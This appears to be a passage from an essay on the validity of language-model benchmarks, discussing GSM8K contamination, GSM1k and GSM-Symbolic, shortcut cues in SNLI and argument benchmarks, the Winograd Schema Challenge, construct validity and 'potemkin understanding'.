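One example is GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, 1,319 of them for testing, which OpenAI published in 2021. The problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to say how many pages he writes in a year (624). By June 2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent, and many researchers suspected that some had been trained on the problems.

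*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K that people wrote without help from language models. Scale AI, which produced GSM1k, says the problems are at about the level of a fifth-grade maths exam. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 remained after this check and a further review. Their answers were slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the two sets comparable, leaving 1,205.

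The researchers used human annotators to check how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K, and succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also did about equally well on both sets, though they are too weak to solve many problems from either.

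Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no fall. Phi-2 lost 6 points. With sets of this size, the interval for that loss is roughly 2 to 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the checks with people make it unlikely that the new problems were harder. Phi-2's score on the original problems exaggerated its ability, but most of that score was not recall, because the model still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

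Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation. Models that gave the GSM8K test problems a higher probability tended to have larger falls in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Some models didn't fit the pattern. Llemma, whose published training data contains a few GSM8K problems, gave the test set a high probability, but its score hardly fell. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, gave the problems a fairly low probability, but its score fell a long way. Its developers had trained it with rewards for correct steps, and the researchers suspect that these rewards passed on GSM8K's lines of reasoning without its text.

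The leading models' scores may have held steady because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination.

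GSM1k was private, but the researchers had to send its problems to commercial developers to test their models. They thought the developers were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept a few back in case. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. A model trained after that release may have been trained on GSM1k as well as GSM8K, and equal scores on both would then be very weak evidence against contamination.

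### GSM-Symbolic and the argument over noise

In *GSM-Symbolic*, published a few months after GSM1k, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated problems from templates instead of having people write them. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with blanks and filled in each template in 50 different ways, which gave 5,000 problems. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause irrelevant to the answer. In one template, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version adds two clauses, a third rate and a discount, which lower the price to $18.

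They tested 25 models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
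| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that language models imitate steps from their training data rather than really reasoning.

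One response, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that 100 problems is a very small sample. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the original problems, so its expected score on another 100 of the same difficulty could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 93. Its score on the new versions, 82.1 per cent, is within that range. In separate statistical tests for each model, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

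Two of those four results look like errors in the original figures. Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version scored 50 and 33 on the original problems, but both scored 25.6 on the new ones, with spreads that match to two decimal places. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score. Gemma-7b's fall of 24 points was the largest for any model, but when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, they found no significant change for Gemma-7b.

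Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact, and found that nearly all the falls in score were significant. They conceded that the falls were not significant under their critics' assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. Treating the score as exact is reasonable for measuring only how models do on these 100 problems. But a claim about whether language models can reason extends well beyond them, so it matters that another 100 might have given a different result.

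The new versions were also harder. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as their example, the original problem has 62 toys in total, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 per cent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's total fall of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the numbers made less than a point of difference.

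Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the altered problems were generally larger than in the originals. They retested 20 of the models, leaving out the commercial ones, with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. The change in score was significant for eight models, but for four of these it was no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. When they changed the worked examples before each problem to call for a short program, so that a computer did the sums, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

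A fall in score that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and most of the 25 models' scores fell. When the ICLR Blogposts analysis compared seven models from different families together, it found weak evidence of a general fall. Most likely, some older models did a few points worse on the new versions, partly because of the arithmetic and partly because the originals were in their training data. This is far from showing that they couldn't reason.

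### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8b and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent when such clauses were added, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis confirmed that every model did significantly worse. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem beforehand, without the extra clause, mostly didn't help.

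People get distracted too. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) cites psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, significantly worse at solving problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give their problems to people, so nobody knows how much ten-year-olds' scores would have fallen. A person who subtracts the small kiwis has probably understood the story but guessed wrongly why it mentions them, since nearly every number in a school problem is there to be used.

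*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested that explanation on newer models in March 2026. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. They tested Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, and at first the scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then rejected any clauses that a sensible reader might take into account, such as a remark that some of a player's three-point baskets had later counted as two-pointers. Only 117 problems were left. On these, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the falls was statistically significant.

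With 117 problems, the test could easily miss a real fall of two or three points, but not a fall of thirty. A more serious worry is that a language model chose which clauses to keep. It may have kept those that language models can easily ignore, in which case the selection would partly explain the result. This is less likely because a second model, given the same instructions, kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, and the falls were still indistinguishable from zero.

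Ambiguity doesn't explain all the mistakes of 2024. One problem asks what Liam should pay *now* for his school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview worked out last year's prices and answered $261.90, which is hard to see as a reasonable reading of the question. Still, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, also did well on the filtered problems. So the original fall probably came from both careless reading and unclear questions, and nobody can say how much each contributed without the original problems.

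### Renewing a benchmark

A benchmark that keeps changing could avoid what happened to GSM8K. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one, *MMBench-Live*, for models that take in both images and text. Their program starts from an existing benchmark, MMBench, and identifies what each task is meant to test. It then searches the web for suitable recent images and has language models write questions about them. For each question, a model also writes a plan for finding the answer with software tools. The program discards the question unless a second model, which can't see the image, reaches the same answer from the tools' output.

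The first update produced about 5,900 items. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Human checkers found 96 per cent of the answers correct, which would leave about 230 wrong. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to separate the top two of the six models in the main comparison, which scored 83.10 and 83.04 per cent.

Liu and colleagues wanted the new version to rank models as the old one did. Across the six models, the correlation between old and new scores was 0.89 for averages but only 0.52 for individual tasks. The two versions therefore give fairly similar overall rankings, but much less similar results for what each model is good at. A perfect match would be suspicious, because a clean version ought to change the order if contamination had helped some models more than others.

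Cheap renewal works for questions that a language model can write and check. Esposito and Zhang argue that such questions soon stop being useful. In their model, an item's power to tell leading systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. An item that every system solves is useless even if it has never leaked, and a perfectly pitched item is useless once z reaches 1. As systems improve, only harder items will do, and few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing items will rise faster and faster. This follows from their assumption that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, which is plausible for research-level mathematics but less so for stories about clocks.

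### Items that a model can use but not learn

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing items in a form that a model can answer but not train on. They call a dataset contamination-resistant if its plain text can be transformed so that a model still performs the task properly on the transformed version, but training on that version does not improve the model's general performance. Recovering the plain text from the transformed version should also be impractical, the model's output should be similar for both versions, and it should be possible to convert the transformed version for use with other models.

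Their method relies on how transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The model can then generate the next word from these stored vectors without the original words, which ordinary training requires. A benchmark's designers could therefore publish the vectors for each question, along with one more vector for the question's last token, and give only the answer in plain text.

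Al-Lawati and colleagues raise several objections to their own method. Attackers have already reconstructed text from such vectors, although this is harder with the designs that many current models use. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the vectors for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, though compression might reduce this to 350 megabytes. Each set of vectors is made for one model, and converting it for another may introduce errors. Conversations don't fit the format well, because each question depends on the previous answer. Nobody can read the items to check their quality.

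Asking a model to repeat the question may be an easier attack than reconstruction. If the vectors let a model continue from the question, a developer could add that instruction and collect the text. A dataset could also satisfy the definition's second condition and still let a model memorise its answers, because memorising an answer doesn't improve general performance. A developer might do this by training the model to produce each published answer after the published vectors. The proposal draws on other researchers' results about converting and compressing vectors, and someone would have to try it on a real benchmark to find out whether it works.

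### Answers that nobody had

The surest way to keep an answer out of the training data is to ask a question that nobody has answered. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A model could not produce a long, correct proof by guessing, although a guess about whether the conjecture is true would be right half the time.

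No training text contained this proof, so the models can't have copied it. Their training data certainly included a great deal about related problems, and they may have combined known methods in a new way, but mathematicians do that too, and we count it as mathematics. The proof is much stronger evidence of competence than any score on school arithmetic, and no rewording or change of numbers could call it into question.

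But this result is a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score, which estimates how often a model succeeds on a certain type of question. The conjecture was not chosen at random from open problems, and one success doesn't show how many other problems the models tried and failed to solve. Nor does proving a theorem about waves rule out failure on other tasks, and the same model might still lose track of the time on a clock.

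Finding a new proof also doesn't answer Searle's question of whether a system that manipulates symbols understands them. Lean checks a proof by applying formal rules to symbols, and nobody supposes that it knows what a wave is. Searle would say the same of the system that found the proof. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, but Searle allowed the man in his Chinese room a program of any complexity, so he would treat a new theorem as another correct answer produced by following rules.

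## Passing uncontaminated items by shortcuts

A model can answer unpublished test items correctly without using their meaning. If stories like the one about the clock usually end with the object in the last place mentioned, a program that always picks that place will do well even on unpublished items, without any stored answers. The program relies on a shortcut, which is a feature of the items that predicts the right answer and can be used without the ability the test is meant to measure.

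Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, and they call it a problem of construct validity. A construct is something a tester can't observe directly, such as reasoning or reading comprehension. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the ability, as a reading test would if every story were about an object moving between buildings. In construct overrepresentation, the score also reflects something else, such as a candidate's typing speed. Contamination and shortcuts both lead to overrepresentation, because the score partly reflects stored answers or the habits of the people who wrote the items.

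### What a clean score estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what a benchmark score can support by itself. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a test of n items, a model f has the error rate

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its right answer. The tester wants to know R(f), the error rate to expect on fresh items from the same source. R̂(f) is a good estimate of R(f) if the items are independent of the model, if the tester draws them independently from one source, and if there are enough of them. Contamination makes the items depend on the model's training. A shortcut is compatible with all these conditions.

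If 90 per cent of the stories end with the object in the last place mentioned, a program that always picks that place has an expected score of 90 per cent. A large, secret, randomly chosen test will measure this accurately, but the tester would be wrong to conclude from the score that the program can follow a story. Freiesleben and Zezulka split this conclusion into two further inferences, first from these items to other problems of the same general kind and then to the ability itself, and each needs its own evidence.

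### Answers from half an item

An easy way to look for shortcuts is to delete part of each item and see whether the model can still answer. In natural language inference, the model has to judge how two sentences are related, so it should do no better than guessing if it sees only the second one. But in 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple text classifier could correctly label about 67 per cent of the items in SNLI from the second sentence alone, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences had left clues in them, for example by using words like "nobody" when they had to write a contradiction.

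*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports a similar weakness in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a benchmark of short arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but supports the opposite claim if they all do.

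Guessing gives 50 per cent on this benchmark, and only one system in an earlier competition had scored above 60. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 77 per cent in the best of 20 training runs, three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked for cues in the wording. In 64 per cent of the items, the word "not" appears in only one of the two statements, and that statement is the right one 61 per cent of the time. A program that followed this cue where it applied and guessed elsewhere would score only 0.64 × 61 + 0.36 × 50, or about 57 per cent. But other words were also cues, and BERT could combine them. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the two statements alone, its best run still scored 71 per cent, even though it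 had no argument to assess.

They explained the remaining six points by adding the gains from restoring the reason (four points) and the claim (two). This sum is not very convincing, because it compares only the best runs. The median run did worse with the reason or the claim restored than with neither.

Niven and Kao got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they added a mirror image of every item. They negated the claim, so that the other statement became the right answer. Each word in the statements now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, so a model that relied on those words would get one item of each pair wrong. BERT's accuracy fell to 53 per cent in its best run and about 50 per cent in its median run.

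The benchmark's designers had seen the same effect but interpreted it differently. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that their models did no better than guessing after they added mirrored items to the training data. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words. Niven and Kao's results suggest that the models had depended on the words, and failed because the mirrored items made the words useless as clues to the answer.

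These results are about old models and do not show that such cues explain current models' scores. BERT learnt its cues from 1,210 training items from the same source as the test items. A current chatbot usually answers without specific training on the benchmark, so it has less opportunity to learn the habits of the benchmark's writers, unless its developers included the benchmark's training portion, as OLMo 2's developers did with GSM8K. It may still have learnt broader habits. For example, the models that subtracted the small kiwis in 2024 may have learnt that school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers.

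A tester can check a current model the same way as an old one. For the clock item, the tester deletes the story and keeps the question and its four options. A model that gets well over 25 per cent of such items right must be using something other than the stories, whether a cue in the options or a leaked answer.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, Hector Levesque, who devised the Summation Room, proposed a safeguard similar to mirrored items. He wanted a test that was easy to mark and that a machine could pass only by understanding. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern presented the test as an alternative to the Turing test.

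The test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The best-known pair begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends in either "large" or "small". "It" refers to the trophy when the last word is "large" and to the suitcase when the last word is "small". People see this at once, presumably because they know what happens when you put things into containers. The test is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in his 1972 thesis.

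The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that this cancels out any clue that does not involve the changed word. For instance, a program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about only one sentence in each pair, so its expected score is 50 per cent.

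The pairing does not protect against clues in the changed word, so the writers had to avoid those. They ruled out a pair in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast (or so slow), since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Writing good pairs was much harder than the organisers had expected. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences.

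Some researchers doubted the test from the start. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. The only competition was held in 2016, and the best of six systems scored 58 per cent on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems.

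Large pretrained language models then raised scores sharply within a year. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues got 72.5 per cent on the standard collection by training BERT further on pronoun problems. That November another team reached 90.1 per cent with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In 2020 GPT-3 got 88.3 per cent with no special training. People average about 92 per cent on sentences of this kind.

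### How the models got through

A language model can answer these questions by substitution. The tester replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and takes as the answer whichever version the model assigns the higher probability. This is very close to the text prediction the model learnt in pretraining. The model could be drawing on something like knowledge of containers, or on narrower patterns in how people write about trophies and suitcases, and the tester cannot tell which from the score.

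Some of the sentences were easier than their writers realised. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so the verb alone shows what "it" refers to. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences, or 13.6 per cent of the collection. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would score only about 57 per cent, so obvious associations cannot account for a score of 90 per cent.

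In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues suggested that the progress was also partly due to lenient scoring, less obvious cues and knowledge that had leaked from large training sets. When they changed the task format, training and scoring to correct for these, the models' performance dropped significantly.

If sentences are scored separately, a model that ignores the changed word still scores 50 per cent, even though it gets no complete pairs right. A model that gets 90 per cent of the sentences right could get 80 to 90 per cent of the pairs right, depending on whether its mistakes fall in different pairs or in the same ones. Counting only complete pairs is therefore a fairer test of whether the model responds to the changed word.

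The sentences had also been online for years. Six problems in a commonly used training set closely resemble sentences in the standard collection. Elazar and colleagues later estimated that up to 30 per cent of the challenge's test items might be in the training text for Llama and other models.

WinoGrande, a much larger benchmark, was meant to repair the challenge. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and the designers then filtered out those whose wording gave away the answer. They used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a vector and trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. Then they repeatedly discarded problems that more than 75 per cent of the classifiers got right, which left 12,282.

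The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues calculated that 56 per cent of the remaining sentences have no partner, so pairing no longer protects them. Some cues also survived the filter. One problem says that Justin has been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and asks which of them had "terrible nerves". By 2021 a model had reached 91 per cent on WinoGrande, compared with 94 per cent for people.

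Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's organisers, conclude that the challenge failed as a test of common sense. Part of their case is out of date because it rests on the nonsensical answers that language models often gave in 2022. They also report that models which chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. Their argument that the challenge covers too little of common sense doesn't depend on any particular model. Only one of the published pairs concerns what people know about other people's beliefs, and hardly any concern crafts or farming. Even a fair score of 100 per cent would leave most of common sense untested, so the challenge suffers from underrepresentation as well as from cues and leaks.

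### Pronouns in ordinary text

Researchers tended to assume that a model which could handle Winograd's difficult pronouns could also handle easier ones. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis, Ian Porada states this as a condition that he can test. If U(θ, C) is the score of system θ on a challenge set C, then

U(θ, C) > U(φ, C) should imply U(θ, D) > U(φ, D)

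for any other system φ and any other dataset D for the same task. In other words, the better system on the hard items should also be better on ordinary ones.

He compared Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with Maverick, a smaller system trained specifically to work out which expressions refer to the same thing. He first gave Llama 32 solved examples. Five of the eleven datasets contained sentences like Winograd's, and the other six contained pronouns from existing texts such as news, web forums and exam passages. In every case the system chose between two candidates. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of the datasets.

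| Dataset | Maverick | Llama 3.1 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd sentences | 71% | 82% | 84% |
| OntoGUM (mixed texts, including web forums) | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo (English exams) | 94% | 88% | 95% |

Llama was better on four of the five challenge sets and Maverick was better on pronouns from existing texts, so the condition does not hold. The combined system used Maverick for whatever a text mentioned often and Llama for the rest. It did at least as well as either system alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes. Porada thinks contamination is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the pattern also appears on datasets that have probably not leaked.

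He suggests substitution may be part of the explanation. In a Winograd sentence, the right noun is the one that best replaces the pronoun, which suits a model trained to predict text. In ordinary writing, the pronoun's gender or the structure of the sentence may settle what the pronoun refers to. However, giving Llama the gender of each expression raised its score on one dataset by only a point, and indicating whether each was singular or plural didn't help.

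Maverick's advantage also calls for some caution, because its training data included texts in which experts had marked what refers to what, and experts follow different rules for this. When a passage says that melting permafrost can destroy trees, and then that trees fall into holes, the PreCo annotators count both mentions of "trees" as the same thing. Under the rules for OntoNotes, which Maverick trained on, the two mentions normally would not be counted as the same. In a separate comparison of seven datasets, Porada found that systems lost marks in such cases because they followed one set of rules and the test used another, so a low score can reflect a disagreement about definitions.

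Porada does not claim that language models cannot resolve ordinary pronouns. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model might beat Maverick on every dataset. But high scores on Winograd sentences did not show that Llama 3.1 could resolve pronouns in ordinary text, and anyone who claims that a newer model can will have to test it on such text.

### What validity researchers ask for

Few benchmark designers examine their tests this closely. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. They started with 46,114 articles and used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522. A group of 29 experts then kept 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each.

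Almost all of the articles had at least one weakness. Most (78 per cent) defined the ability they claimed to measure, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions. Only 53 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than one in ten relied on complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since two experts who read the same article often disagreed. On a sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

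Bean and colleagues ask designers to first define the ability and say what they are leaving out, then measure separately whatever else the items require. For example, if a clock benchmark accepts only answers in a strict format, the tester should measure how often the model gets that format wrong on questions it can certainly answer. They also recommend choosing items that represent the whole task, not just those at hand. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from such exams is weak evidence of how well a model does harder arithmetic.

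This advice would have improved the argument benchmark, but it might not have fixed the Winograd challenge. Levesque had thought carefully about what he wanted to measure and which cues to exclude, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would need common sense for a task because people seem to use it. Such an assumption is hard to check by inspecting the items, and Freiesleben proposes looking at how scores on different tests relate.

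### Networks of abilities

Freiesleben's proposal goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network. Such a network is a set of expected relations between the ability, other abilities and the tasks that people use to measure them. No single task defines the ability, and a test of it is valid if the scores show the expected relations.

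His example is reasoning, and he takes its network from a well-supported theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning includes narrower skills such as continuing a number sequence, judging whether a conclusion follows and planning several steps ahead. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Reasoning should have little to do with emotional intelligence.

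A designer would first write down this network and then build a benchmark for each narrow skill. Two independent benchmarks for continuing sequences should give high scores to the same models. The designer would then combine the results into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities across many models. Reasoning scores should correlate with working memory scores, which psychologists call convergent evidence, but not with emotional intelligence scores, which they call discriminant evidence. If reasoning and emotional intelligence scores did correlate, the reasoning test might be measuring something that both tests share, such as skill with multiple-choice questions.

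A network for reading comprehension could work in much the same way. It would include understanding the passage about the Vargas' clock, resolving pronouns and judging whether one sentence implies another. If a model did very well on Winograd's pronouns but badly on ordinary ones, its results would not fit the network, and the designer would have a reason to suspect the Winograd score even before anyone had found a cue that gave away the answers.

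When the scores don't fit, however, either the test or the network may be wrong. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Perhaps the reasoning benchmarks are faulty, or perhaps the two abilities go together in people but not in language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to adopt the standards that psychologists use. That is sensible for now, but it gives no way to tell when the network should change.

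A more basic objection is that the method needs a theory of the ability before testing starts. Freiesleben accepts that his network for reasoning is a theory of human cognition, and that using it for language models assumes it applies to them too. He defends it as a starting point because people will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense. He also accepts that researchers who use different networks have different ideas of reasoning.

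Theories of meaning disagree about which tasks belong at the centre of the network for understanding. Someone who thinks that words get their meaning from inference would choose inference tasks. Someone who requires contact with the world would choose naming and sorting objects, and might consider a text-only model's excellent scores on everything else irrelevant. The network makes each theory's expectations explicit enough to test, but we have to choose the theory on other grounds. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores, so for him even a perfect fit with the network, however large the correlations, would not be enough.

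### When size explains the correlations

Language models also differ from people in a way that makes correlations between their scores hard to interpret. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so two tests can agree closely without measuring the same ability. The standard correction for a shared cause z is the partial correlation

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

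where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y. Suppose that scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence have a correlation of 0.64 across a group of models, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with model size. The top line is then 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. What looked like a strong link between the two abilities disappears among models of the same size.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, builds this idea into a fuller statistical model. Social scientists had already looked for a few hidden abilities behind many benchmark scores, but they left out model size, and the main ability they found was largely a proxy for it. Computer scientists had predicted scores from size but ignored measurement error. In Kearns's model, size influences abilities, which influence scores, and each score includes some error. When he fitted the model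 to results from a public leaderboard, it described the scores better than the social scientists' approach and predicted results on new benchmarks better than the computer scientists' approach.

Kearns hopes that combining many benchmarks will also reduce the damage from faults such as contamination, since errors tend to cancel out in a large collection. That works for independent errors, such as an occasional wrong answer key, but less well for leaks or shortcuts, which mostly push scores up. If crowd workers leave the same kinds of cue in five inference benchmarks, a model that exploits those cues will do well on all five. A researcher analysing the scores will then find a consistent ability behind them, and could easily call it "understanding".

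## Testing whether a model's answers fit together

Most benchmarks mark each answer separately and add up the marks. A tester can also ask several questions about the same thing and check whether the answers agree. Someone who knows what a haiku is can normally define one, recognise one and write one, and will still judge their own poem to be a haiku a minute later. If a model says that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, but then accepts a poem with lines of four, nine and six, a test that asked only for the definition would miss the problem. People who think that words get their meaning from inferences would consider this kind of agreement most of what a test of understanding has to check.

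In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked why examiners can judge a person's understanding of a concept from so few questions, and whether the same questions work for language models.

### Why a few questions are enough for a person

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the strings it accepts and 0 to the others. The correct interpretation is f\*. Nobody can check a person's answers on the whole of X. If the concept is a type of poem, for example, there are endless possible poems to check. But people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so the set of human interpretations, F_h, is small.

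A keystone set is a smallest set of strings S that separates the correct interpretation, f\*, from all the human mistakes. If f belongs to F_h and agrees with f\* on every string in S, then f is f\*.

Suppose, to keep the example small, that people ever get haikus wrong in only two ways. Some think that the middle line has eight syllables, and others think that any three short lines will do. They would judge three poems as follows:

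| Syllables per line | Correct interpretation | "The middle line has eight" | "Any three short lines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | accept | reject | accept |
| 5-8-5 | reject | accept | accept |
| 4-6-4 | reject | reject | accept |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself because, among people, only those who interpret "haiku" correctly reject it. Once a person has rejected it, the tester can predict what they will say about every other poem. A program that rejects every poem also gets the keystone right, but it will reject the next genuine haiku too. The single question worked for people because nobody misunderstands haiku in a way that leads them to reject every poem.

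In Mancoridis and colleagues' terms, a model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone set but not everywhere else. They took the name from Potemkin villages, façades that give an illusion of substance, and they call each string that the model gets wrong a potemkin. Questions designed for people are valid for models if models interpret concepts in the same ways as people, or F_l = F_h. (It would be enough for every model's interpretation to be one that some person might have.)

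This problem does not come from leaked items, since the program that rejects everything had no access to the poem. A score on a fair sample of exam questions still predicts the score on another sample, but examiners usually want to know whether the candidate can use the concept outside the exam.

### Defining a concept, using it and marking the result

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts and got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on every concept it had defined correctly.

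In classification, the model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was whatever most of three psychologists had said. In generation, the model wrote an example under constraints, such as a piece about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. One editing task was a haiku that lacked the start of its first line:

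> \_\_\_ man
> It's better for you to wane
> Let it float away

The gap needs four syllables. GPT-4o had just explained the 5-7-5 pattern correctly, but it failed to fill the gap.

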